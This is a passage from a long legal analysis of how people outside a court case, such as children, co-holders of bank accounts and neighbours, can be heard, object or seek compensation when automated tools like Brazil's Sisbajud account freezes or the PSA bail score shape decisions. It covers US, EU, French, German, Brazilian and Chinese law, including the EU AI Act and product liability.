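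Joinder depends on a party or the judge thinking of the outsider. Rule 19 requires whoever brings a claim to name any people they know of who should be joined but haven't been, and to explain why. A drafting tool could check for missing people, for instance by alerting the judge to a second name on a title deed. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles only two-party disputes, so the parties would presumably have to give it up to add the roofer.

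An outsider can ask to join the case, which is called intervention. Under Rule 24, a federal court must admit someone who asks in time and claims an interest in the property or transaction in dispute, if the decision could make that interest harder to protect, unless an existing party already represents it adequately. In *Trbovich v. United Mine Workers* (1972), the Supreme Court called the burden of showing inadequate representation "minimal". The woman could argue that the restaurant doesn't adequately represent her because it may settle at any moment. The landlord would reply that her heating gives her no legal interest in the restaurant's lease. If the landlord wins that argument, the court may still admit her if her claim shares a question with the main case, but it must consider whether this would cause undue delay.

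Other courts are stricter. In *Case 6* (Zußner, 2026), lawyers from different legal systems apply their own rules to an invented dispute in which a government algorithm flags an unemployed man for benefit fraud and an organisation of unemployed people wants to join his case. In German administrative courts, outsiders cannot join a case unless the court summons them, which it can normally do only if the judgment could affect their own legal position. The EU's courts let someone with a direct and existing interest in the result intervene, but only to support arguments that a party has already made. The organisation could arguably join in the EU's courts, but not in Germany's.

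If software sets an eviction date as soon as the landlord files, the woman has no pending case to join. American courts sometimes let people intervene after judgment, mainly to appeal, but anyone who asks must explain why they didn't do so earlier. Rules 19 and 24 also cover only civil cases, so they don't help the children in the bail example.

### Being heard without becoming a party

A friend of the court, or amicus curiae, is an outsider who gives a court information or arguments, usually in writing. Friends of the court generally need permission or the parties' consent, but they don't have to show that the decision will affect their own rights. They have no control over the case and cannot appeal. The Centre for Child Law at the University of Pretoria was a friend of the court in *S v M*, the South African case about sentencing a mother.

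Filing a brief suits an appeal that will set a rule for many families, such as one about how courts may use a bail score. Nobody has time to write a brief for a five-minute bail hearing. Briefs also favour organised groups, since a trade association can follow the court's calendar and pay a lawyer, while a child's grandmother probably can't.

Crime victims have stronger rights. Under the US Crime Victims' Rights Act, they must receive timely notice of any public hearing in a federal trial court about release, a plea or a sentence, and they can be heard there. If the judge refuses to hear them, they can go to the appeals court, which normally has to decide within 72 hours.

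But the Act covers only people directly and proximately harmed by the charged offence. In *In re Antrobus* (2008), the parents of a woman killed in a Salt Lake City shooting wanted to speak at the sentencing of the man who had illegally sold the killer a handgun. The trial judge ruled that their daughter was not a victim of the sale, and the appeal court refused to intervene. The neighbour in the bail example could face a similar objection, because the charge is for illegally possessing the gun, not for the threat. The nine-year-old who is afraid of her mother has an even weaker claim.

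A victim's right to be heard applies at a public hearing. If software released defendants online without a hearing, a victim might be notified of the release but have no opportunity to object.

A child may need someone to speak for her. An English family court deciding whether to take a child into care must appoint a guardian for her unless it is satisfied that she doesn't need one. In the United States, federal child-protection grants require states to provide a similar representative in every abuse or neglect case that reaches court. A guardian recommends what would be best for the child, while a lawyer who takes instructions from the child argues for what she wants. These may differ if, for example, a nine-year-old is afraid of her mother but still wants her to come home. Criminal courts don't normally appoint either for a defendant's children.

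The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which contains the best-interests rule mentioned earlier (Article 3), also gives children a more general claim to be heard. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them, directly or through a representative, in any proceedings that affect her. The court must give those views weight according to her age and maturity.

The UN committee that monitors the convention reads both articles broadly. In its General Comment No. 14 (2013), it applied article 3 to children whose parents are in trouble with the law, and said courts should explain how they assessed the child's interests. A judge could not base that explanation on a risk score that has no information about the child. But the committee's comments don't bind courts, and the United States has never ratified the convention. In other countries, the convention's effect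 depends partly on national law, as in Malaysia.

### Challenging a judgment afterwards

An outsider who did not take part in a case may still be able to sue separately. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), Black firefighters had sued the city of Birmingham, Alabama, for discrimination, and the settlement set goals for hiring and promoting Black staff. White firefighters then sued, claiming that the city had denied them promotions because of their race. They had known about the first case but had not joined it in time. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let their claim proceed. The majority held that the parties to a case must bring in anyone they want the judgment to bind, and that outsiders have no duty to intervene.

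Congress soon limited this rule for employment discrimination. Since 1991, people generally cannot challenge such a judgment if they had notice and a reasonable chance to object, or if someone in a similar position has already challenged it on the same grounds. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court listed other exceptions. For example, a judgment can bind absent members of a properly run class action or someone who later acquires property from a party.

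A judgment can also hurt someone it doesn't bind. The woman upstairs could still sue the landlord over her heating, but suing wouldn't restore it while she waited for a hearing. The right to bring a second lawsuit is less useful when software carries out an order quickly, because there is less time to get a hearing before the harm starts.

French law lets an outsider challenge the original judgment through *tierce opposition*, or third-party opposition. Anyone with an interest may use it if they were neither a party to the case nor represented in it. The time limit is normally 30 years from the judgment, or two months if someone has formally notified the outsider of the judgment and the deadline. The judge can suspend enforcement in the meantime. If the outsider wins, the court withdraws or changes only the parts of the judgment that harm them, and the rest normally still applies between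 the original parties.

If the woman upstairs lived in France and a court accepted that she had an interest in the case, she could ask the judge to delay the closure until March without affecting the landlord's claim for unpaid rent. The long time limit also helps someone who learns of an automatic decision late.

She would still need to know what to challenge. If the judgment only repeats a date that software chose, she can't tell whether the software took her heating into account. Under French rules on algorithms in public administration, an outsider can lack this kind of information. Maximilien Lanna, who covers France in *Case 6*, explains that authorities must publish the rules behind their main algorithms, but that in principle only the person a decision concerns can ask how those rules were applied to it. Even that person may learn little if the algorithm is meant to detect fraud.

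### How does a Brazilian court freeze a shared account?

Many legal systems have a special procedure for people whose property a court has seized from someone else. In US federal criminal cases, a co-owner cannot join the trial to contest forfeiture, but she has 30 days after notice of a forfeiture order to ask for a hearing. There she must show that she had the better right to the property at the time of the crime, or bought it later in good faith. Brazil's version, *embargos de terceiro* (third-party objection), has to work quickly because the country's system for freezing bank accounts is largely automatic.

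Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, runs the system, called Sisbajud. When a judge decides to freeze a debtor's money, the software sends the order to the debtor's banks. In 2019, its predecessor froze R$55.9 billion under about 18 million decisions, of which R$31.2 billion became court deposits for paying creditors, according to Informe Manaus' *Transição para novo sistema de penhora on line começa em agosto*. The figures don't show how much of the money belonged to people who owed nothing.

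In an invented example, Bruno owes a supplier R$12,000. He shares an account with his sister Ana, who owes nothing. The account holds R$10,000, of which R$8,000 came from her wages. The supplier asks the court to freeze Bruno's money. Under Brazil's civil procedure code (Câmara dos Deputados, 2015), the judge orders the freeze without warning him. Exame's *Devedores poderão ter contas bloqueadas em até 2h; entenda projeto do CNJ* (2026) explains that a warning would let the debtor move the money first. That is also a good reason not to warn Ana, since she might tell her brother.

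Under the regulation in CNJ's *Portaria No 3, de 14 de outubro de 2024* (2024), banks search for the debtor's taxpayer number. The regulation protects some outsiders. If Bruno only managed his mother's account as her representative, the bank would reply that he was not a customer, and her money would not be frozen. The regulation has no separate rule for joint accounts.

Suppose the bank freezes all R$10,000 for a debt of R$12,000. The code requires the judge to cancel any excessive freeze within 24 hours of the bank's response, but a simple check against the debt would find no excess. As with a bail tool, the system's measure doesn't account for the person who bears part of the harm.

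The law on who owns the money is fairly clear. The STJ, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, unanimously held that a creditor normally cannot take the whole balance of a joint account for one holder's debt (STJ, 2022). Courts presume that the holders own equal shares unless someone proves otherwise. The rule doesn't apply if a law or contract makes both holders liable, or if the creditor is the bank that keeps the account. Ana can expect to recover R$5,000, or R$8,000 if she can prove where the money came from.

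Co-holders of joint accounts have had to go to court to claim their share. In a case over R$15,254.30 in an account that a father shared with his indebted son, the state court of Minas Gerais (TJMG) held that the creditor could take only half of the balance on the day of the freeze in 2008. Jorge Neto, Cavalcante and Fracappani report in *A execução trabalhista envolvendo penhora de conta bancária conjunta* that freezes in employment cases often hit joint accounts, sometimes with a holder who isn't a party to the case, but their abstract gives no count.

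### How long does it take to release the money?

Ana may learn of the freeze when a shop declines her card. The code requires the court to notify Bruno after the freeze. A judge who identifies a third party with grounds to object must have that person notified too, but the judge may not know that Ana exists. The steps for preparing a freeze order in CNJ's *Manual Básico* (2026) cover salary accounts and minimum amounts, but don't include a question about co-holders. By contrast, under the code, a court that seizes a debtor's home must normally notify the debtor's spouse as well.

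To object, Ana has to give the court that ordered the freeze some initial proof that the money is hers and that she isn't a party to the case. Bank statements and payslips might be enough. If the judge accepts the proof, the code requires the court to suspend the measures against her money. The judge can make her give security before she gets the money back, unless she can't afford to.

The first two time limits in the table are part of a new timetable for banks. The others come from the code, where limits are in working days unless stated in hours.

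| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Bank restricts the account | 2 hours after receiving the order at 13:00 or 20:00 |
| Bank reports to the court | 19:00 the same day, or noon on the next working day |
| Debtor claims that the law protects the money | 5 days after notice |
| Bank lifts the freeze if the debtor's claim succeeds | 24 hours |
| Judge makes a first decision on a co-holder's objection | 10 days, the code's general limit, which a judge can extend for good reason |
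| Creditor answers the co-holder's objection | 15 days |

Suppose the bank takes two hours to freeze the account on a Monday afternoon. Ana finds a lawyer, collects her payslips and files her objection on Tuesday of the following week. If the judge suspends the freeze that Friday, Ana will have waited 11 days, or 22 if the judge takes the full ten working days. If the judge wants to hear the supplier first, Ana could wait well over a month.

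The regulation keeps money frozen until a judge orders its release or transfer. It also requires the CNJ to send courts a report every six months on money they have neither released nor transferred, which suggests that some of it stays frozen for a long time. A bailiff can send a freeze order but cannot lift one. This prevents bailiffs from releasing money by mistake, which a debtor could exploit at once, but it also means fewer people can correct a mistaken freeze.

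The two-hour freeze is not yet standard. Five banks signed an agreement in May 2026 to develop the new functions over 18 months, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Novo bloqueio judicial automático de contas será implantado de forma gradual* (2026). Banks had previously taken one to two days. Banco do Brasil, one of the five, told the newspaper that nothing had changed yet for its customers. In November, aRede's *Bloqueio judicial de contas* (2026) still described faster freezes as a promise.

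A longer freeze could hurt Ana more than a faster one. A standard order covers only what is in the account when the bank carries it out. Judges can also have the system repeat an order automatically for up to 30 days, according to the earlier manual (CNJ, 2024). The new version will replace these repeated orders with one that applies to every deposit for up to a year, until the bank has frozen the full debt. If Ana's next R$3,000 in wages reached the account, the bank would freeze another R$2,000, bringing the total frozen to R$12,000, of which R$10,000 was hers.

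Ana can't count on the judge to act unprompted, because STJ (2024) held that judges may not release protected sums below 40 times the monthly minimum wage unless the debtor asks. Brazil's banking federation took part in that case as a friend of the court. Bruno could claim this protection and free the account for both of them, but he might have left town. Ana would still have her own claim as an owner.

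Someone with no link to the debtor can also lose access to an account. In a case that reached a federal appeal court (TRF1, 2024), a person argued that a court had frozen their account because of a mix-up over taxpayer numbers. The lower court rejected the objection but found, on its own initiative, that the law protected the money from seizure.

Bank records don't always show who owns the money in an account. In a case about an account that a court had frozen before a divorce, Portugal's Supremo Tribunal de Justiça held that someone who isn't an account holder may claim that the frozen money belongs to them. An automated search for co-holders could miss, for example, a grandmother who kept her savings in the couple's account.

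Brazil is also extending the search to property in other people's names. CNJ's *Provimento N. 255 de 19 de agosto de 2026* (2026) requires courts to set up units that look for debtors' assets, including those that someone else holds as a front. The units' tasks include using artificial intelligence. The policy requires human supervision, but none of its 13 listed aims mentions people who aren't parties. If a program suggests that Ana's car really belongs to Bruno, a debtor, she needs to know the reason and not just a score. If the reason is that Bruno paid for the car, for example, she can respond with a receipt showing that she did.

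One improvement would be to build the presumption of equal shares into the freeze. For a debt D and a balance B in an account with n holders, the bank would freeze

the smaller of D and B / n

In Ana's case, that is R$5,000, so the freeze would cover R$3,000 of her money instead of R$8,000. But debtors could then protect half their savings by adding a relative to the account. A court could reduce that risk by freezing the other half for two days and having the bank notify the co-holder at once. The supplier would have those two days to produce evidence that the money was Bruno's.

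### Who may sue in China?

Xixin Wang explains in *Case 6* that China's Administrative Litigation Law lets people challenge an official decision if they are its target or if their legal interests are related to it. If a government agency, rather than a court, had frozen the shared account, Ana could probably sue in her own right without waiting for Bruno. She would also have some help with an unexplained score, because the agency would have to justify its decision in court, and Wang expects that an agency accused of using a biased algorithm would have to disclose the parameters it used.

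The law offers less protection to people without a legal interest of their own. A shopkeeper who lost Bruno as a customer would probably have no claim. An organisation cannot sue on behalf of its members, and non-governmental organisations cannot bring public-interest cases against the administration. Prosecutors can, but only in certain fields, such as the environment and food safety. People would therefore have to challenge a faulty program through individual cases, even if it affected thousands of families.

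China has separate remedies against courts. An outsider who claims property that a civil court is seizing can object in writing, and the court must examine the objection within 15 days. An outsider who missed a civil case through no fault of their own can ask a court to cancel or change a judgment that harms them. They must do so within six months of when they learned, or should have learned, of the harm. This limit is much shorter than the French one, so the winning party gets certainty sooner, but someone who is slow to discover an automatic order has less protection.

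### What would more participation cost?

If Brazilian courts had spent ten minutes looking for affected outsiders in each of their 18 million decisions in 2019, they would have needed 3 million extra hours, or about 1,700 people working full time for the year. Checking only the accounts with more than one holder would take far less time, and the banks' computers could identify those accounts.

Delay can also hurt outsiders. While a bail court looks for someone to represent the four-year-old, his mother stays in jail, which is the harm the representative might want to prevent. The Crime Victims' Rights Act limits delays for enforcing victims' rights to five days. In Brazil, the creditor may be a child whose father hasn't paid maintenance. The code lifts the usual protection of wages for such debts, and a slower freeze would give the father time to empty the account.

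Participation also reduces privacy. If a court notifies Ana, she learns that her brother is in debt. If a lawyer tells a public bail hearing that a girl is afraid of her mother, the mother will hear it and the neighbours may too. A leak from a system that records co-holders and children would also expose more information. In July 2025, someone used Sisbajud to obtain registration data on 11,003,398 people who had keys for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, according to Itabira Online. The data did not reveal balances or let anyone move money.

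Courts can limit what they reveal. A child can speak to a judge in private or through a representative, although the mother's lawyer needs to know enough to respond if the judge relies on what the child said. Ana needs even less information to protect herself. Her bank could send her the case number, the amount frozen and how to object, without mentioning why Bruno owes the money.

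## What must courts and developers do, and who is liable when someone is harmed?

Intervention and third-party opposition work only if an outsider learns of the case and acts in time. Other rules place duties on those who build or use the tool. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. If a tool still contributes to harm, the injured person or their family may seek compensation, but both the developer and the judge are hard to sue.

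### Which court tools are high-risk?

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by purpose. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems* summarises the two most relevant entries. Point 6, on law enforcement, includes tools that estimate whether someone will become a victim of crime or will reoffend. Point 8 covers tools that help a court establish the facts and the law, as well as similar tools in arbitration, so an AI arbitrator could be high-risk too.

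A tool can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it only prepares material for a decision. The European Commission gives the example of software for courts with many similar cases, which extracts the relevant facts from each claim, finds similar earlier decisions and suggests text for the ruling. The Commission treats the whole package as high-risk because its combined outputs may influence the result, but says that software that only extracted and grouped the facts could qualify for an exemption.

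This exemption could hurt the woman who lives above the restaurant if the extract leaves out the letter about her boiler. The judge still has the full file, but courts buy such software so that judges don't have to read all of it.

Some court tools may not legally count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written entirely by people. Software that freezes every account bearing a debtor's name would probably fall outside the Act. A points-based risk score is harder to classify because the finished tool only adds up points, but researchers may have derived those points from data.

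### Who belongs in the impact assessment?

Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using most Annex III tools. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the tool, identify the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", and set out the specific risks to each category. It must also explain how people will oversee the tool and what the body will do if harm occurs.

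That wording does not limit the list to parties to the case. A European court that adopted a bail tool should therefore list children who may lose their carer, relatives who share the defendant's home, and people the defendant may threaten. An assessment that listed only defendants would be hard to defend, because jailing a parent affects a child's family life.

But the assessment deals with categories of people, so it can't reveal that a particular defendant has a frightened child. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't require it. The article also doesn't forbid using a tool that the assessment found to be risky, so a court could thoroughly assess the effects on children and then use a tool that ignores them.

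Such a page could still help a charity challenge the tool. Public bodies must enter a summary of the assessment in an EU database when they register their use of a high-risk system. The public can read the entries for court tools. Entries for police tools go into a closed section and omit the summary, so Spanish families could not use the database to find out what the police had written about children and VioGén. A private arbitration service would probably not have to write an assessment, since Article 27 mainly covers public bodies and private bodies that provide public services.

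Developers must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18. They must also explain the system's limitations to its users. For a bail score, the most useful explanation might be that the score contains no information about anyone who depends on the defendant.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required sentencing reports with COMPAS risk scores to include written warnings. One warning was that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. None of the warnings mentioned the defendant's family, but another court could add one that did.

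### Who can ask for an explanation?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an "affected person subject to a decision" the right to have the court, or whoever else used the AI system, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

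It is unclear whether the nine-year-old in the bail example could use this right. A court could say that only her mother is "subject to" the bail decision. The girl's representative could reply that the decision significantly affects her too, and that the preamble describes the right without the words "subject to". The narrow reading is closer to the article's text, which a preamble cannot override. But the broad reading fits the article's purpose better, because a decision about one person can harm another's health or rights.

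Article 85 gives a wider right to complain, because anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can go to the national supervisory authority. A grandmother could ask the authority to check whether the court in her daughter's case had assessed its bail tool, but the authority could not interfere with the judge's decision.

### When do the duties start?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. For Annex III tools, including those used by police and courts, the impact assessment and the developers' duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

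The Act will cover a system already in service on that date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that installed a bail tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before it had to assess the effects on defendants' children.

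The regulation does not list Article 86, the right to an explanation, among the postponed provisions. But that right applies to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III tools as high-risk is postponed. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 against a court before December 2027.

### Data protection and guidance for courts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A separate directive contains a similar rule for criminal cases.

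Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a score when a human signs off on the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A defendant could make the same argument about a judge who nearly always follows a risk score.

The defendant's children could not bring a claim under Article 22 if the system has no data about them, even though the missing data is the problem. The article protects the data subject, meaning the person whose data the system processes. Ana, the sister in the Brazilian example, would have a stronger claim under European law. A bank that froze her joint account would be processing her data as well as Bruno's, and she could argue that the freeze significantly affected her.

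The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, uses broader terms in its 2024 Framework Convention on AI. The convention doesn't specifically mention people outside a court case, but it requires states to adopt measures that give "affected persons", where appropriate, enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed. States must also take account of children's particular needs. A child whose mother goes to jail because of a risk score is an affected person in the ordinary sense. But the convention addresses states and lets them choose how to comply, so a family would usually need a national law to rely on.

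UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (December 2025) are voluntary. Their 15 principles include human oversight, contestability and participatory design. None is specifically about people outside the case, but a court could use participatory design to give them a say, for example by inviting a charity for prisoners' families to help it choose a tool.

The English judiciary has focused on judges' responsibility for the AI output they use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, says that AI will support judicial decision-making but not replace it. Judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use, and they remain "fully accountable", according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The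 statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which also makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name.

None of these rules requires a judge to look for people outside the case. The current pilots include summarising documents, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). As with Learned Hand, checking each sentence of a summary won't reveal an omission. But the statement creates a steering group as the only route for overseeing new tools and pilots, and that group could ask developers whom a tool leaves out before any judge relies on it.

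### Does it help if a human decides?

Many of these rules are based on the assumption that people are safer if a human makes the final decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examined four possible reasons for giving people a general right to a human decision. Humans might be more accurate across a whole population. The person being judged has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons. Machine decisions might be poorly reasoned or take too little account of the individual. They might also harm people other than the person being judged.

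Huq concluded that none of the four justifies a general right. For most concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination, he favored giving people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." He usefully compares machines with real judges, who also make mistakes and can be hard to question.

Huq's alternative would do little for outsiders unless it also covered their interests. The tool in the earlier bail example was calibrated, but its recommendation didn't account for the children. Whether a right to a human decision would help them depends on what the human knows.

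A judge who sees only the score cannot tell a mother of two from a woman who lives alone, and can at best allow for the average defendant. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants with a score of 0.3 care for young children, and releasing them endangers nobody. Release costs 3, and detention costs 2.5, or 3.5 for a carer. The average cost of detention is then

2.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.7

Detention still looks better than release, so the judge jails all 100 defendants at a total cost of 270. A judge who asked about children could release the 20 carers and jail the other 80:

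20 × 3 + 80 × 2.5 = 260

Asking saves 10 across the 100 hearings, or 0.1 per hearing. It is therefore worthwhile if asking the question and checking the answer together cost less than one twenty-fifth of the cost of jailing one person. The answer needs checking because some defendants might falsely claim to have a child.

Most judges see more than a score, but requiring a human to decide doesn't guarantee that they will. The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay alert to over-reliance and override the output. This helps a judge who has a reason to doubt the recommendation, but it doesn't supply facts that the tool never had.

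Sir Colin Birss, who leads on AI for the English judiciary, called ChatGPT "jolly useful". He explained that he had given it a task to which he already knew the answer, so he could tell whether its answer was acceptable. That is a sensible way to check a summary of the law, but it doesn't work for finding a neighbour or child the judge doesn't know about, because the judge has no answer to compare with the draft.

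A more useful rule would specify what the judge has to find out. It could require the judge to ask who depends on the defendant and who is afraid of the defendant, and to record the answers. *Kurt v. Austria* already requires European authorities to look for everyone in danger from domestic violence. An appeal court could use the written answers to check that the judge had asked, which it cannot do with only a signature under a recommendation.

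### How does the Public Safety Assessment work?

The best-known American lawsuit over a bail tool concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the score that Dane County tested. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private charity, developed the PSA. It uses only nine recorded facts, so nobody has to interview the defendant. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence.

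The score for missing court uses these points:

| Fact on record | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates in the past two years | 4 |
| Any missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

The maximum is 7 points, which the PSA converts to the six-point scale. Suppose the mother in the bail example has one earlier conviction and missed one hearing last year. She gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, which becomes a score of 4. A man with the same record and no family gets the same score. The new-crime score also depends on whether the defendant is under 23 and whether they have served a jail or prison sentence, and the violence flag depends partly on whether the current charge is violent.

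New Jersey has used the PSA since January 2017, when a reform almost ended money bail there. Court staff calculate the scores, a separate framework turns them into a recommendation about release conditions, and the judge makes the decision. Unlike New York, New Jersey tells judges to consider the safety of other people.

A New Jersey judge has to give a written explanation for departing from the recommendation, but not for following it. This makes more work for a judge who wants lighter conditions for the sake of a defendant's children than for one who follows the recommendation without considering them. The explanation is useful for review, but the law could require one in both situations.

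### Why did June Rodgers lose?

June Rodgers's son was murdered in 2017, allegedly by a man a New Jersey court had released a few days earlier. She sued the foundation under the state's Product Liability Act, which makes manufacturers and sellers strictly liable for certain defective products, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (Krause, 2020), a federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the PSA was not a "product". The Act doesn't define the word, so the court used the definition in the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. That definition covers tangible personal property distributed commercially, and other items whose distribution and use are similar enough. Nobody distributed the PSA commercially, a finding that Rodgers did not challenge on appeal. The PSA was also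 a formula, and under the Restatement, information, ideas and recommendations are not products. The trial court had added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free-speech problems.

The ruling doesn't decide whether the PSA was badly designed or contributed to the killing. The trial court had also dismissed the case because Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the tool caused her son's death, but Krause did not need to consider that reason. The decision is non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts, and it rests on a prediction of how New Jersey's Supreme Court would read the state's law.

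Rodgers's son was outside the criminal case, but the PSA's estimate covered people like him, because it measured the danger that a defendant posed to the community. Rodgers complained that it did this badly. A child whose mother goes to jail would instead complain that the tool was never meant to measure the harm that jailing her does to the child.

The prediction that other courts would follow the ruling and reject strict liability for AI now looks too confident. Fierro, Segura and Tabibkhoei, three product liability lawyers writing for defendants, made it soon after the ruling. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A company that sells a program to courts would also find it harder than a charity to argue that it doesn't distribute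 its product commercially.

### Could a family prove that the tool caused the harm?

Even if a court accepted that a score was a product, the family would have to connect it to the death. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges release 80 of every 100 similar defendants without a tool and 90 with it. If one of the 90 kills somebody, and the ten extra people are no more dangerous than the rest, the chance that the tool led to the killer's release is

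10 / 90 ≈ 11%

American civil courts usually require claimants to show that what they allege is more likely than not. Even if the tool led judges to release all 100, the figure would still be only 20%. A family could have a stronger case with evidence about the particular decision, such as a written statement from the judge that they released the person because of the low score.

American courts have also treated the link between release and later violence as too weak for liability. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), a parolee had murdered a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. The US Supreme Court rejected a federal civil rights claim against the parole officials because her death was too remote a consequence of their decision to release him.

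### Would European product law help?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, which removes the obstacle that defeated Rodgers's claim. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Any natural person who suffers a covered type of harm can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product.

The directive might still not cover a tool like the PSA. It does not treat mere information as a product, and people can calculate a PSA score by hand from a published table. It also covers only products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A charity that gave away a scoring table might avoid liability on either ground, but a company that sold courts a working program probably would not.

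The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If a released defendant shot a neighbour, the neighbour's injury would qualify. A child who lost her carer might have a qualifying injury if a doctor diagnosed a psychological illness, but not if she was miserable and had to change schools. Ana could not claim for her weeks without wages, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

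The injured person must also show that the tool was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single bad outcome doesn't prove this, because even if a tool correctly assigns 100 people a 5% risk of violence, about five of them will commit violence. A claimant would have a stronger case by showing that the tool consistently underestimated a certain kind of danger, or left out a group that the court was legally required to protect.

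A European developer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. If a statute forbade a bail tool from considering danger to neighbours, the developer could probably rely on this defence if a released defendant hurt a neighbour. The defence would be weaker if the law merely failed to mention neighbours.

The directive helps claimants prove that a product was defective. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a developer who had never considered the risks to children might face this presumption. The developer's liability also stays the same if someone else, such as the released defendant, contributed to the harm.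 These rules could make a claim possible, but a family would still have to address the judge's role in the decision.

### Can an outsider sue the judge?

In the United States, a judge is usually immune from claims for damages over judicial decisions, and a 2026 ruling applied this rule to a judge accused of leaving a decision to AI. Yona's *No Can Sue* describes the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a man sued the Nevada judge handling his divorce. She had rejected five of his motions because they lacked a required heading. He said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and took this as proof that she had relied entirely on AI.

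The man argued that a judge who delegates everything to AI isn't performing a judicial act. The federal court disagreed and dismissed the case on 12 August. It considered whether issuing the ruling was a normal judicial function, and whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, concerned a case before her, and arose from dealing with her in her official role. The court concluded that issuing a ruling "is clearly a normal judicial function" (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). Judicial immunity applies even if a judge acts in error or maliciously.

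The court did not decide whether the judge had used AI, and Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she did. The man had also brought at least nine earlier federal lawsuits over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges. But the reasoning did not depend on the weakness of his evidence, so it would probably protect a judge who really had left everything to AI.

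Immunity protects judges from pressure by angry litigants, who can appeal instead. This justification is weaker for people outside the case, who normally can't appeal. In the leading precedent, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge was immune from a lawsuit over his approval of a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. Nobody had notified the girl or appointed anyone to represent her, and she was told that surgeons were removing her appendix. She found out years later, after she had married, and sued with her husband.

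English judges have broad immunity too, so their October 2026 statement that they are "fully accountable" for AI outputs doesn't mean a family can claim damages from them. They are held accountable mostly through appeals, published reasons and the disciplinary system. An outsider can complain about misconduct, but overlooking someone in a draft would rarely count.

In Europe, a family may have a better chance against the state. Stefany González Escarraman's husband killed her after the VioGén software had rated her risk as negligible. Her relatives won their case against Spain without having to prove that the software was a defective product. The mother in *Kurt* lost, but the judges did examine whether the authorities should have recognised the danger to her son.

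American law offers less. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a mother repeatedly asked the police in a Colorado town to enforce a restraining order after her estranged husband took their three daughters. He killed all three. The US Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced, so her claim against the town failed.
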